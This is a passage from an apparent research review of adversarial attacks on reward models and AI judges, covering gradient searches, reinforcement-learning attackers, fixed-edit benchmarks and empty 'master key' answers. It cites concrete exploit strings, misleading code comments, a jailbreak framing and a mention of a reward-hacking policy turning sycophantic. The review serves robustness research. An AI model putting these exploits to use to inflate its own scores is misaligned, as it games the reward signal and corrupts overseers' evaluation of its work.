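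The researchers then removed "in one word" from the prompt and allowed longer answers. The highest-scoring answer for "best thing ever" scored +9.7 and began `Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**`. For "worst thing ever", one high-scoring answer opened with `PHD HERE` and ended with `This famous response WINS!`, which looks like an appeal to authority followed by self-praise. The top-scoring strings were ungrammatical but stayed on topic, and many contained emoji. When the researchers searched for low scores instead, they found runs of code fragments scoring as low as −17. The name of a religious group also appeared among the lowest-scoring short strings for both "greatest" and "worst".

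This was a demonstration on one small model, with a handful of runs and no gold judge, so it gives no attack success rate. It also gives little reassurance about gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used only scores to find nonsense on a much larger model, including code-like strings. Their responses could run to 2,048 tokens, about a hundred times the length of the longest GCG answers.

A policy would rarely sample strings like these. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) measured the perplexity of GCG's output in a related setting, where GCG searched for three-token suffixes that would make a language-model judge answer "YES". GCG's suffixes had perplexities between $10^6$ and $10^8$, compared with 1 to 100 for successful suffixes sampled from the model's own predictions. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a model would write a three-token suffix with a perplexity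 of a million about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

### Gradient attacks on scalar reward models are rare

Using gradients to attack a scalar reward model is the most literal form of white-box exploitation, but there are very few published examples. In one, researchers ran a coordinate-gradient search on the Starling-7B reward model to study the KL penalty. A table of earlier attacks in Zhang and colleagues' paper lists only one gradient method, which targeted language-model judges, but the table omits the GCG run on the 2B model.

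Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They attacked three models from Skywork's second generation, including the 8B model that leads RewardBench 2. They first removed every prompt on which any model they were evaluating already made a mistake. They then took 100 prompts from that benchmark, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones, and edited the rejected responses until they outscored the chosen one.

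Their gradient attack follows HotFlip and uses the gradient to propose token swaps. It keeps the 16 best versions of the text at each step, tries 16 changes to each, and runs for up to 512 steps, so it can score about 131,000 texts per response. They also ran the same search with two sources of changes that don't use the reward model's gradients: words that a separate language model proposed to fit the context, and crude edits such as typos and deleted or repeated words.

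| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Crude edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 86.3% (230 steps) | 95.0% (111) | 86.0% (198) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 68.3% (308 steps) | 89.7% (180) | 57.3% (347) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 88.0% (166 steps) | 93.7% (118) | 84.0% (215) |

The percentages are the share of rejected responses that ended up outscoring the chosen one, and each failure counts as 512 steps in the step counts. The attack also takes little compute. A gradient-guided run against a 3B reward model took about 24 hours on a single H100 data-centre GPU, or roughly five minutes per response.

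Gradients helped surprisingly little. On the 1B model they did no better than typos, and on all three models the context-based swaps succeeded more often and in fewer steps. This fits the finding by Hayase and colleagues that GCG's gradient is a weak signal. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) measured the signal in attacks on search engines' text-matching models, where the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Unlimited scoring is clearly valuable to an attacker, but there is little evidence that gradients add much to it.

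The success rates depend on the rejected response still being worse after hundreds of edits, which no gold judge checked. In one published example, against a reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained themselves, the prompt asked for instructions for making something hateful, and the chosen response was a refusal. After 195 context-based swaps, the end of the rejected response had turned into broken sentences saying that such content was illegal and could not be allowed. The refusal was still better because the harmful instructions remained at the start of the rejected response, but some of the gain in score was probably deserved. Gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense instead, so their successes are easier to accept without a judge.

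### Gradient attacks on process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran gradient attacks on three open process reward models. They took wrong solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and searched for one block of tokens that would raise all their scores at once. Because the solutions were wrong, any large increase was undeserved.

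The researchers combined each model's step scores according to what those scores mean. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which comes in 1.5B and 7B versions, estimates at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, so its reward for the whole solution is the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores steps to find the first mistake, so its reward is the lowest step score.

The attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in\mathcal{B}} R(q,\tau\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(e), \qquad \Omega(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

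where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of problems $q$ with their wrong solutions $\tau$, and $e$ is the added block of $k$ tokens. The search uses the Gumbel-softmax method described earlier, so each position in the block starts as a blend of tokens, and $p_{i,v}$ is the weight of token $v$ at position $i$. The term $\Omega$ is the entropy of those weights. A position split evenly between two tokens adds 0.69 to it, a 99-to-1 split adds 0.06 and a single token adds nothing. Subtracting the entropy therefore pushes the search towards real tokens. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, which lets the search explore before it has to commit.

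The researchers optimised the block on eight solutions to problems from 2024 and tested it on eight solutions to problems from 2025. These are the average rewards:

| Model and problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B, training | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B, held out | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B, training | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
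| Skywork-7B, held out | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B, training | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B, held out | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The attack on Skywork-1.5B clearly worked. Rewards can't exceed 1, so an average gain of 0.619 over eight held-out solutions means at least five of them scored higher. The added tokens were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They came after the solution, close to where the model's final score is read, which may have made the attack easier.

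In a separate experiment on this model, Tiwari and colleagues left out the entropy term and added a single vector that didn't have to match any real token. That vector raised the rewards substantially, whereas one real token had added only 0.03 on held-out problems. Nobody could type such a vector into a response, so the result is more informative about the network than about practical attacks.

The study doesn't compare the inflated scores with the scores of correct solutions, which an attacker would need to beat. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to that comparison by requiring a verified change in whether the solution is correct, then checking whether the attacked version scores higher.

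### When an attack fails

Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen-7B "resists optimization entirely". A successful attack proves that a reward model has a flaw, because anyone can check the result by rescoring the text. A failed attack could mean either that no text exploits the model or that the search didn't find one. Unlike gradient search, exhaustive search can determine which is true.

Weak searches have often made models look safer than they are. Tamber and colleagues attacked a text-matching model that they had trained to withstand typos. Their search succeeded 9% of the time when it scored about 8,000 texts per attack, and 78% of the time when it scored 16 times as many. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes a similar case with SecAlign, a defence that trains chatbots to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read. Standard GCG failed against it, but an attack designed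 around the model's architecture broke it. GCG also did no better than a greedy search without gradients that used the same number of steps and candidates.

The Qwen result looks more like a failed search than a robust model. The search was meant to raise the reward on its eight training solutions, which averaged 0.658 with nothing added, but it ended at 0.437 with 100 added tokens and 0.355 with one. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and it is hard to believe that every one of them, including a space or a line break, would nearly halve the average reward. Scoring them all on the eight solutions would show whether any single token raises the reward, and would take about 1.2 million evaluations, fewer than a single run by Tamber and colleagues.

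Tiwari and colleagues attribute the result to using the lowest step score as the reward. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.2. Tokens that raise the second score to 0.8 bring the reward only to 0.6, because the third step is now the lowest, and they may also lower the first score. The added text also has to come before the mistake to affect how the model scores it, so the researchers put it between the question and the solution. This explains why rewards might be hard to raise on Qwen, but not why a search for higher rewards would settle on tokens that lower them so much.

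Inserting almost any text there may do harm, and the search may have recovered only part of the loss. Some evidence supports this. The researchers measured the size of the high-reward region around each block, and for 100 tokens on Qwen it was almost four times as large around the optimised block as around random tokens. So the search found something better than random text. For one token, though, the regions were the same size.

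The search method is another reason for doubt, since Gumbel-softmax did far worse than GCG in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. The entropy term may also have hindered the search. At its final weight, 100 positions each split evenly between two tokens would add a penalty of 6.9, while the reward can't exceed 1. Late in the search, settling on a single token at each position could therefore affect the objective far more than choosing good tokens. Tiwari and colleagues used one random seed and don't report trying GCG.

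The sample is also too small to support a claim of resistance. Qwen's average reward before the attack was 0.658 on the training solutions and 0.287 on the held-out ones, a large gap between two sets of wrong solutions to similar problems. The drop from 0.287 to 0.245 on held-out problems totals a third of a point across eight solutions, which a single solution could account for.

Qwen also wasn't robust more broadly. It gave those wrong training solutions an average score of 0.658 before any attack, and when the researchers trained a policy against it, rewards reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process reward models with simple edits that don't affect correctness and found that Qwen's was especially sensitive to increases in the number of steps. The trained policy could write any text, however, while the gradient attack had to leave the wrong solution in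 place, so the policy's success doesn't prove that any block of tokens would make the gradient attack succeed.

Skywork-7B's apparent robustness is doubtful for similar reasons. Its one-token search also ended below where it started, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although a good search should do at least as well with more tokens. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger model's size partly protects it. But among the scalar Skywork models that Tamber and colleagues attacked, the 3B model was the most resistant and the 8B model did no better than the 1B.

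## Reinforcement learning as the attacker

The searches described so far mostly look for one text at a time. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write high-scoring text, then get an attack for a new prompt just by sampling from that model. The training algorithms are the same ones developers use for RLHF. To steer training towards the reward model's errors, the attacker changes either the reward function or the reward model's input.

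Ordinary RLHF is a poor way to find a reward model's errors. Good answers also earn high scores, so nothing in the reward pushes the policy towards bad ones, and some steering is needed. Bukharin and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF as a baseline, training a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In their synthetic experiment, this policy met the strict criterion for an attack on only 1.3% of test prompts. Its answers were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Against three released reward models, human annotators confirmed 18% to 24% of its attacks.

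### Rewarding disagreement between two models

Adv-RM, the attack that Bukharin and colleagues designed, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. The policy earns most for responses that the target scores well and the second model scores badly. Both models' scores are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

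where $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A response below it incurs a large penalty $C$, so the policy has to keep the target's score above average before anything else counts. (The paper's appendix gives $C$ as −25, presumably a sign error, since subtracting −25 would reward failure.)

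The weight $\lambda$ determines which disagreements between the two models are rewarded most. Suppose one response scores 6 on the target and 3 on the second model, while another scores 1 and −2. The gap is 3 in both cases, but the first response is probably good, since both models rate it highly. With $\lambda = 1$, both responses get the same reward. With $\lambda = 10$, the first gets −24 and the second gets 21.

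Bukharin and colleagues tried weights of 8, 10 and 12 on the second model's score. At a weight of 10, lowering that score by 0.1 standard deviations counts as much as raising the target's score by one standard deviation. Adv-RM therefore favours responses that the target rates as somewhat better than usual and the second model rates as terrible. These may not be the responses to which the target gives the highest undeserved scores.

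The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes four responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three. Training takes about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, the same as an ordinary RLHF run in the paper. Afterwards, a filter keeps only responses that clear the threshold and have an unusually large weighted gap between the two scores.

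Removing one component at a time shows how much each contributes in the synthetic experiment:

| Version of Adv-RM | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.9% |
| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weights on the two models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold | 0.0% |

The 92.9% is the success rate on training prompts under the strict criterion. For each test prompt, the researchers generated four attacks and kept the one with the largest weighted gap, and the complete version succeeded every time. The zero in the last row is expected, because without a threshold the policy can get a large reward for text that both models score badly, and such text doesn't fool the target.

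The second model in this experiment differed from the target only in the random seed that set the order of its training data, but it was still a useful check on the attacker's text. The weighted gap correlated at −0.70 with the gold judge's score on the attacker's responses, compared with −0.05 on ordinary responses. Two nearly identical models can therefore score bad text very differently once an attacker looks for such differences.

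Adv-RM can't find errors that the two models share, because a response that both overrate gets little or no reward. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and it matters more for open reward models because many share base models and training data.

### Faults in three released models

For the released models, Bukharin and colleagues used only the loose criterion.

| Target | Second model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
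|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house NVIDIA model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

A perfect record on about 50 samples is good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. The other two human figures each have a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, so they don't show that either Nemotron model is more robust than the other.

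The attacker found a different fault in each model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded long answers that had gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model gave unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation. The first two are clear errors. Some of the unpunctuated responses may still have been useful, which could be one reason the annotators confirmed fewer of them.

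Llama 405B's 24% is the outlier. One possible explanation is that a judge misses gibberish inside a long answer more easily than an answer that only repeats the question. Another is that Llama 405B shares some weaknesses with the target's base model, Llama 3.1 70B, which belongs to the same family. Both explanations are guesses, but the 99% and 82% in the same column show that this judge can recognise other kinds of adversarial response.

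A run of Adv-RM also seems to find only a small share of a reward model's faults. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that its examples are not very diverse, and that this is why adding too many of them to a training set hurts. An audit of this kind therefore can't give a full list of faults.

### Gibberish from renumbered tokens

Adv-RM's policy starts out writing fluent text and mostly stays close to it. Zhang and colleagues designed the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to search text that no fluent model would write.

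A language model outputs a series of numbers, called tokens, that each stand for an entry in its vocabulary. TOMPA replaces these numbers or looks them up in a different vocabulary before the reward model scores the text. Suppose the language model outputs "The dog ran home" as tokens 12, 845, 310 and 77. The reward model might instead receive a programming term, part of a Czech word, a closing bracket and a Chinese character. It scores this text, and the training algorithm uses the score to make the four original tokens more or less likely.

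Zhang and colleagues tested two versions. In identity mapping, the policy and the reward model have different vocabularies, and the token IDs stay the same. For example, when a Qwen policy attacks a Llama-based reward model, the policy outputs token IDs and Llama's vocabulary converts them to text. In random permutation, both models have the same vocabulary, but a shuffle chosen before training and kept fixed throughout maps each ordinary token to another one.

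An ordinary language model almost never samples long strings of gibberish, so training rarely has any to reinforce. TOMPA's mapping solves this exploration problem by turning nearly everything the model writes into gibberish from the first step.

The training algorithm is GRPO, which scores a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and calculates how far each reward $R_i$ is from the group's average:

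$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Because the formula uses only relative rewards, a group of eight terrible responses can still provide a strong training signal. This helps because the permuted responses start with an average reward of −18.15. The attack uses no KL penalty, and its only feedback is the target's scores.

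Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. Success again meant outscoring GPT-5's answer. They targeted two 8B models from Skywork's second generation, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean reward | Success | Qwen-based model: mean reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
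| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, the permuted text scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap to odds of more than 200 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish. When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker's response repeated `Enumeration`, `Concat` and `BrowserAnimationModule` among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

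These reward models give most gibberish low scores, so the attacker had to find exceptions rather than just produce unfamiliar text. In the random-token baseline, each response was 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the scores were low. Before training, the permuted text beat GPT-5 only about 1% of the time.

On the Qwen-based model, random permutation failed on 57 of 800 responses. At least 48 of those failures came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. On the other 94 prompts, the attack worked almost every time. Success against a single GPT-5 answer also depends on how well that answer happened to score, so the success rates are less informative than the large differences in average reward.

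The identity-mapping examples for the Llama-based model contain many copies of one reserved placeholder token. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, and TOMPA replaces any token number too high for Llama with the last valid one, which probably explains the repetition. A developer could easily filter out such tokens, but this wouldn't remove the underlying weakness, because the permutation attack leaves special tokens where they are and its text scores even higher.

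### A sudden jump near the end

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the identity-mapping responses to see how the Llama-based model's score depended on length. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but above +30 at the full 2,048.

The paper concludes that the high reward appears only when the reward model receives enough of the text. However, the experiment doesn't separate length from content. Cutting the text also changes its last token, where a scalar reward model typically computes its score. The final 256 tokens might contain a pattern that produces a high reward at any length. The policy was also rewarded only for complete responses, so training didn't push it to make shorter pieces score well. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or putting them after other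 text, would help distinguish these explanations.

For the same reason, a lower limit on response length might not stop the attack. An attacker could retrain the policy under the new limit, and the truncation test doesn't measure how well that would work.

### Did reinforcement learning beat gradient search?

Zhang and colleagues found gibberish far more extreme than the strings Christian and colleagues found with GCG. The gradient attack by Tiwari and colleagues failed on the Qwen process reward model, but a policy trained on the same model's scores reached the maximum reward within 100 steps.

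None of these comparisons isolates the search method. Christian and colleagues attacked a different, smaller model. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, unlike their gradient attack, was free to write anything, and it ended up writing a single introductory sentence with no mathematics. The closest comparison is on the Llama-based 8B Skywork model, which Tamber and colleagues also attacked. Their gradient-guided swaps made 88% of rejected responses outscore the chosen one, not far below TOMPA's 97.6% and 100%, although the prompts and the criterion differed. Reinforcement learning has produced larger undeserved scores and more obvious nonsense, but no fair test shows that it succeeds more often.

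Length is a plausible reason for the difference. GCG changes one token per round, so 500 rounds could alter at most 500 positions in a 2,048-token response. A policy can change its whole response from one training step to the next. The jump near the end of Zhang and colleagues' responses fits this explanation only if length itself matters.

A policy also learns from many prompts at once, so a pattern that works on one can spread to the rest. What it learns can also transfer between kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" policy to exploit a frozen reward model on code, and it became more sycophantic too, although it received no direct reward for sycophancy. Gradient searches can also optimize one pattern across many inputs, as Wallace and colleagues did with universal triggers,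 but the searches on scalar reward models started afresh for each prompt or response.

The compute needed for reinforcement learning and gradient search is harder to compare. One pass through Zhang and colleagues' training prompts takes 80,000 scores, fewer than the roughly 131,000 that Tamber and colleagues allowed for a single response. But reinforcement learning also requires updating an 8-billion-parameter policy, which takes a lot of compute, while gradient search doesn't train a model. Reinforcement learning probably takes less compute than gradient search to produce thousands of attacks, but more to produce one.

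All three explanations are conjecture. Testing them would require running both methods on the same reward model and prompts, with equal compute and the same length limit.

### Do attacks work on other reward models?

Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between released models, and not at all between the two Nemotron models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Adv-RM rewards the policy for low scores on the second model, which was the 70B Nemotron in the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B. Those attacks were therefore trained not to work on the 70B model. The failure to transfer from the 70B model to the 340B model is more informative, because the second model in that attack was an in-house one. Even that result may be biased if the in-house model resembled the 340B model.

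Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of their two targets, so their success rates don't measure transfer. The large differences between reward models' token rankings suggest that many errors are specific to one model, but this is indirect evidence.

More is known about language-model judges. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise a judge's score when added to any text. They used FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter open model, as a surrogate for judges that an attacker can't access. They tried each word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated this until the phrase had four words. This method needs only scores, although Zhang and colleagues list it as a gradient attack.

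One of the resulting phrases was "informative supercomplete impeccable ovated". These are the average scores for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after adding a four-word phrase:

| Judge | Summaries | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

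The phrases worked well on Llama-2 but had little or no benefit on Mistral. On GPT-3.5 they lowered the scores, although a three-word version for chat replies raised the average to 3.61. Raina and colleagues suggest that the longer phrase may have been fitted too closely to the surrogate.

Transfer was better for a narrower question, whether a chat reply continues the conversation well. Mistral's average rose from 2.01 to 3.27. The paper also reports a rise from 3.02 to 4.32 on GPT-3.5, but it gives the same numbers for FlanT5-xl, which suggests a copying error. The paper's claim that its phrases make ChatGPT give the maximum score regardless of the text appears to depend on this table.

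Raina and colleagues also tried improving the phrases with GCG, but it made the best ones worse. Adding a phrase had given chat replies an average rank of 1.07 out of six, where 1 is best. After GCG, the average rank was 3.56, about the same as with no phrase. GCG can accept swaps that make the text worse, which may explain why it didn't keep a good starting phrase.

Two kinds of judge resisted the attack. When FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of scoring one, the phrases raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. UniEval, an evaluator fine-tuned to score summaries, is more like a scalar reward model. A phrase chosen to raise its overall score lowered that score from 0.80 to 0.73. The phrase was only four words long, however, and a stronger attack might succeed.

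### Which errors models share

An attack trained with reinforcement learning transferred more consistently. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write instructions for a second language model, whose weights stayed fixed. The reward was the score that a judge, Cohere's Command R+, gave the second model's answers. The instructions raised the average score of a small Cohere model from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10.

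They then had three other judges score the same kind of answers. The attack raised the average score from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. Raina and colleagues' phrase lowered all three judges' scores. Human experts who didn't know which answers had been attacked rated the answers 6.22 without the attack and 6.24 with it. Across all the models tested, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning fell from 45.9% to 44.2%.

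Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judges were rewarding layout, because the attacked answers had clearer paragraphs and explanatory headings. If so, the attack transferred because many judges share a bias towards well-organised text. A string of odd words that happens to score well with one network is less likely to score well with another.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) supports this distinction in decision models, which choose an answer and report their confidence in it. Attacks found on one model, Jev, reversed 34% to 52% of the correct decisions of eight open models without further search. Misleading context, such as flawed reasoning, was among the most effective methods, and it worked better on five of the open models than on Jev. Changes to wording and structure reversed less than 13% of decisions on every model.

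Transfer also depends on what the attacker optimises. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG attacks found on one chatbot succeeded 18.4% of the time on average against seven others, and that a less restrictive objective raised this to 50.3%. Poor transfer with one objective therefore doesn't show that the models share few errors.

### Closed models with open relatives

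If a company uses an open reward model unchanged, an attack on the public copy will work on the private one, provided the company formats and processes the text in the same way. It is less clear whether the attack will work if the company first trains the model further on private data. Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment suggests that even a small difference in training can give two models different errors. But Adv-RM searched for those differences, so its success is little evidence of how many errors the models still share.

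An attacker who wanted the attack to transfer would instead reward text that several related open models all score highly. On its own, this could produce good answers rather than exploits. TOMPA's mapping would keep the text unreadable, so high scores from all the models would probably be shared errors. None of these studies tried this combination, and it might fail if related models share few such errors.

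A company can test its own exposure more directly by training an attacker on the open model and scoring the attacker's output with the private version. With 100 prompts and eight responses each, as in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, the private version would need to score only 800 responses. A high success rate would show that further training had left the fault in place, but a low rate would not rule out other attacks.

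## Tests with fixed edits and empty answers

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute. It takes less to test every reward model on the same set of altered or worthless responses. Nobody tailors these responses to a particular model's scores, so any failures occur without optimisation against that model.

### Edits that shouldn't change the ranking

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited RewardBench's prompts and response pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and a few target mathematics, Python code or safety. The researchers tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

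The tests mainly compared rankings, because an edit can justifiably lower an answer's score. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks makes it look slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher.

One edit exploits an accidental formatting difference in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`), while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". One pair asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where side AB is the diameter and angle A is 14°. The correct solution puts the right angle at C, computes 180° − (14° + 90°) = 76° and boxes the result. The wrong solution puts the right angle at B and gives 90 under the heading. The edit swaps the two formats without changing the reasoning, so 76° appears under the heading and 90 appears in the box.

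This swap cut the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on these pairs from 95% to 73%. Across the models, rewards tended to fall for correct solutions and rise for wrong ones, so some of the original accuracy came from format cues. InternLM2-20B, another scalar model, was unaffected.

The table gives the share of pairs that four of the models ranked correctly before and after six of the edits. Skywork-Critic is a generative model and the others are scalar.

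| Edit | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray letter in 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 83% → 65% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 89% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
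| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The last edit lowered accuracy the most. The 8B model scored 22%, far below chance, so it was systematically preferring the wrong program because of the comments. The edit resembles the text that GCG found on a 2B model, which ended with the claim that the response "WINS". The experiment doesn't show how much a policy could gain this way, because no policy would label its own correct code "bad", and Wu and colleagues didn't test "# good" on the wrong program alone.

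Another edit pasted the competing program after each program's final return statement, where it would never run. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 93% to 15%. It may give too much weight to the end of the text, where a scalar model typically computes its score. The generative models did better, at 49% to 81%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because Llama-3-70B rewrote both responses, and a capable model might fix the fault that made one of them worse. Only small manual checks were done to confirm that the meaning stayed the same. The look-alike letters are stronger evidence because a person can't see any difference, although a developer could probably convert them back before scoring.

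Some edits barely affected one model but sharply lowered another's accuracy. One jailbreak prompt tells a chatbot to play an amoral character who never refuses. With this text around the request, a 70B generative evaluator from Meta preferred the refusal to the harmful answer in 8% of pairs, down from 91%, while Skywork's 8B model fell from 91% to 90%. The most accurate scalar model on the unedited pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so a leaderboard position is weak evidence of robustness.

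### Empty answers accepted as correct

Another way to test a reward model is to submit the same worthless answer to every question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on generative reward models that check answers against a reference. The model reads a question, the reference answer and a response, then writes YES if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO if it doesn't. A YES gives a reward of 1, so an empty answer mistakenly marked YES gets the same reward as a perfect solution. With a scalar model, an empty answer does harm only if it outscores better ones.

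Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed, then tested ten responses they call master keys. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive.

These are the false positive rates on MATH, a set of 5,000 school competition problems:

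| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | Average of ten keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 8.3% | 55.2% | 13.8% |
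| OpenAI o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that researchers trained specifically to check answers. That training clearly isn't enough by itself, since General-Verifier accepted a blank on two thirds of the problems. (The paper also trains its own more resistant judges, called Master-RMs.)

A low rate on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.7% on a mixed set of general-knowledge questions but 28.2% on problems from the AIME. o1 averaged 0.4% on the AIME but 17.6% on GSM8K, a set of much easier arithmetic problems. Multi-sub RM stayed at or below 0.5% for every key on four of the five datasets, but it accepted a blank answer on 11.5% of the questions in the fifth, NaturalReasoning.

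Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict these failures either. On VerifyBench, which tests judges on real answers, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 95.0% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 94.3%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer, overlooking the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, which fits this explanation. But on NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge couldn't have solved questions it didn't see, so the remaining errors must have another cause.

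Telling the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. This combination reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average on the general-knowledge questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Newer judges and different prompts

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems, using one string from each of 14 families of worthless answer, including a lone `{`, random gibberish and "Thought process:".

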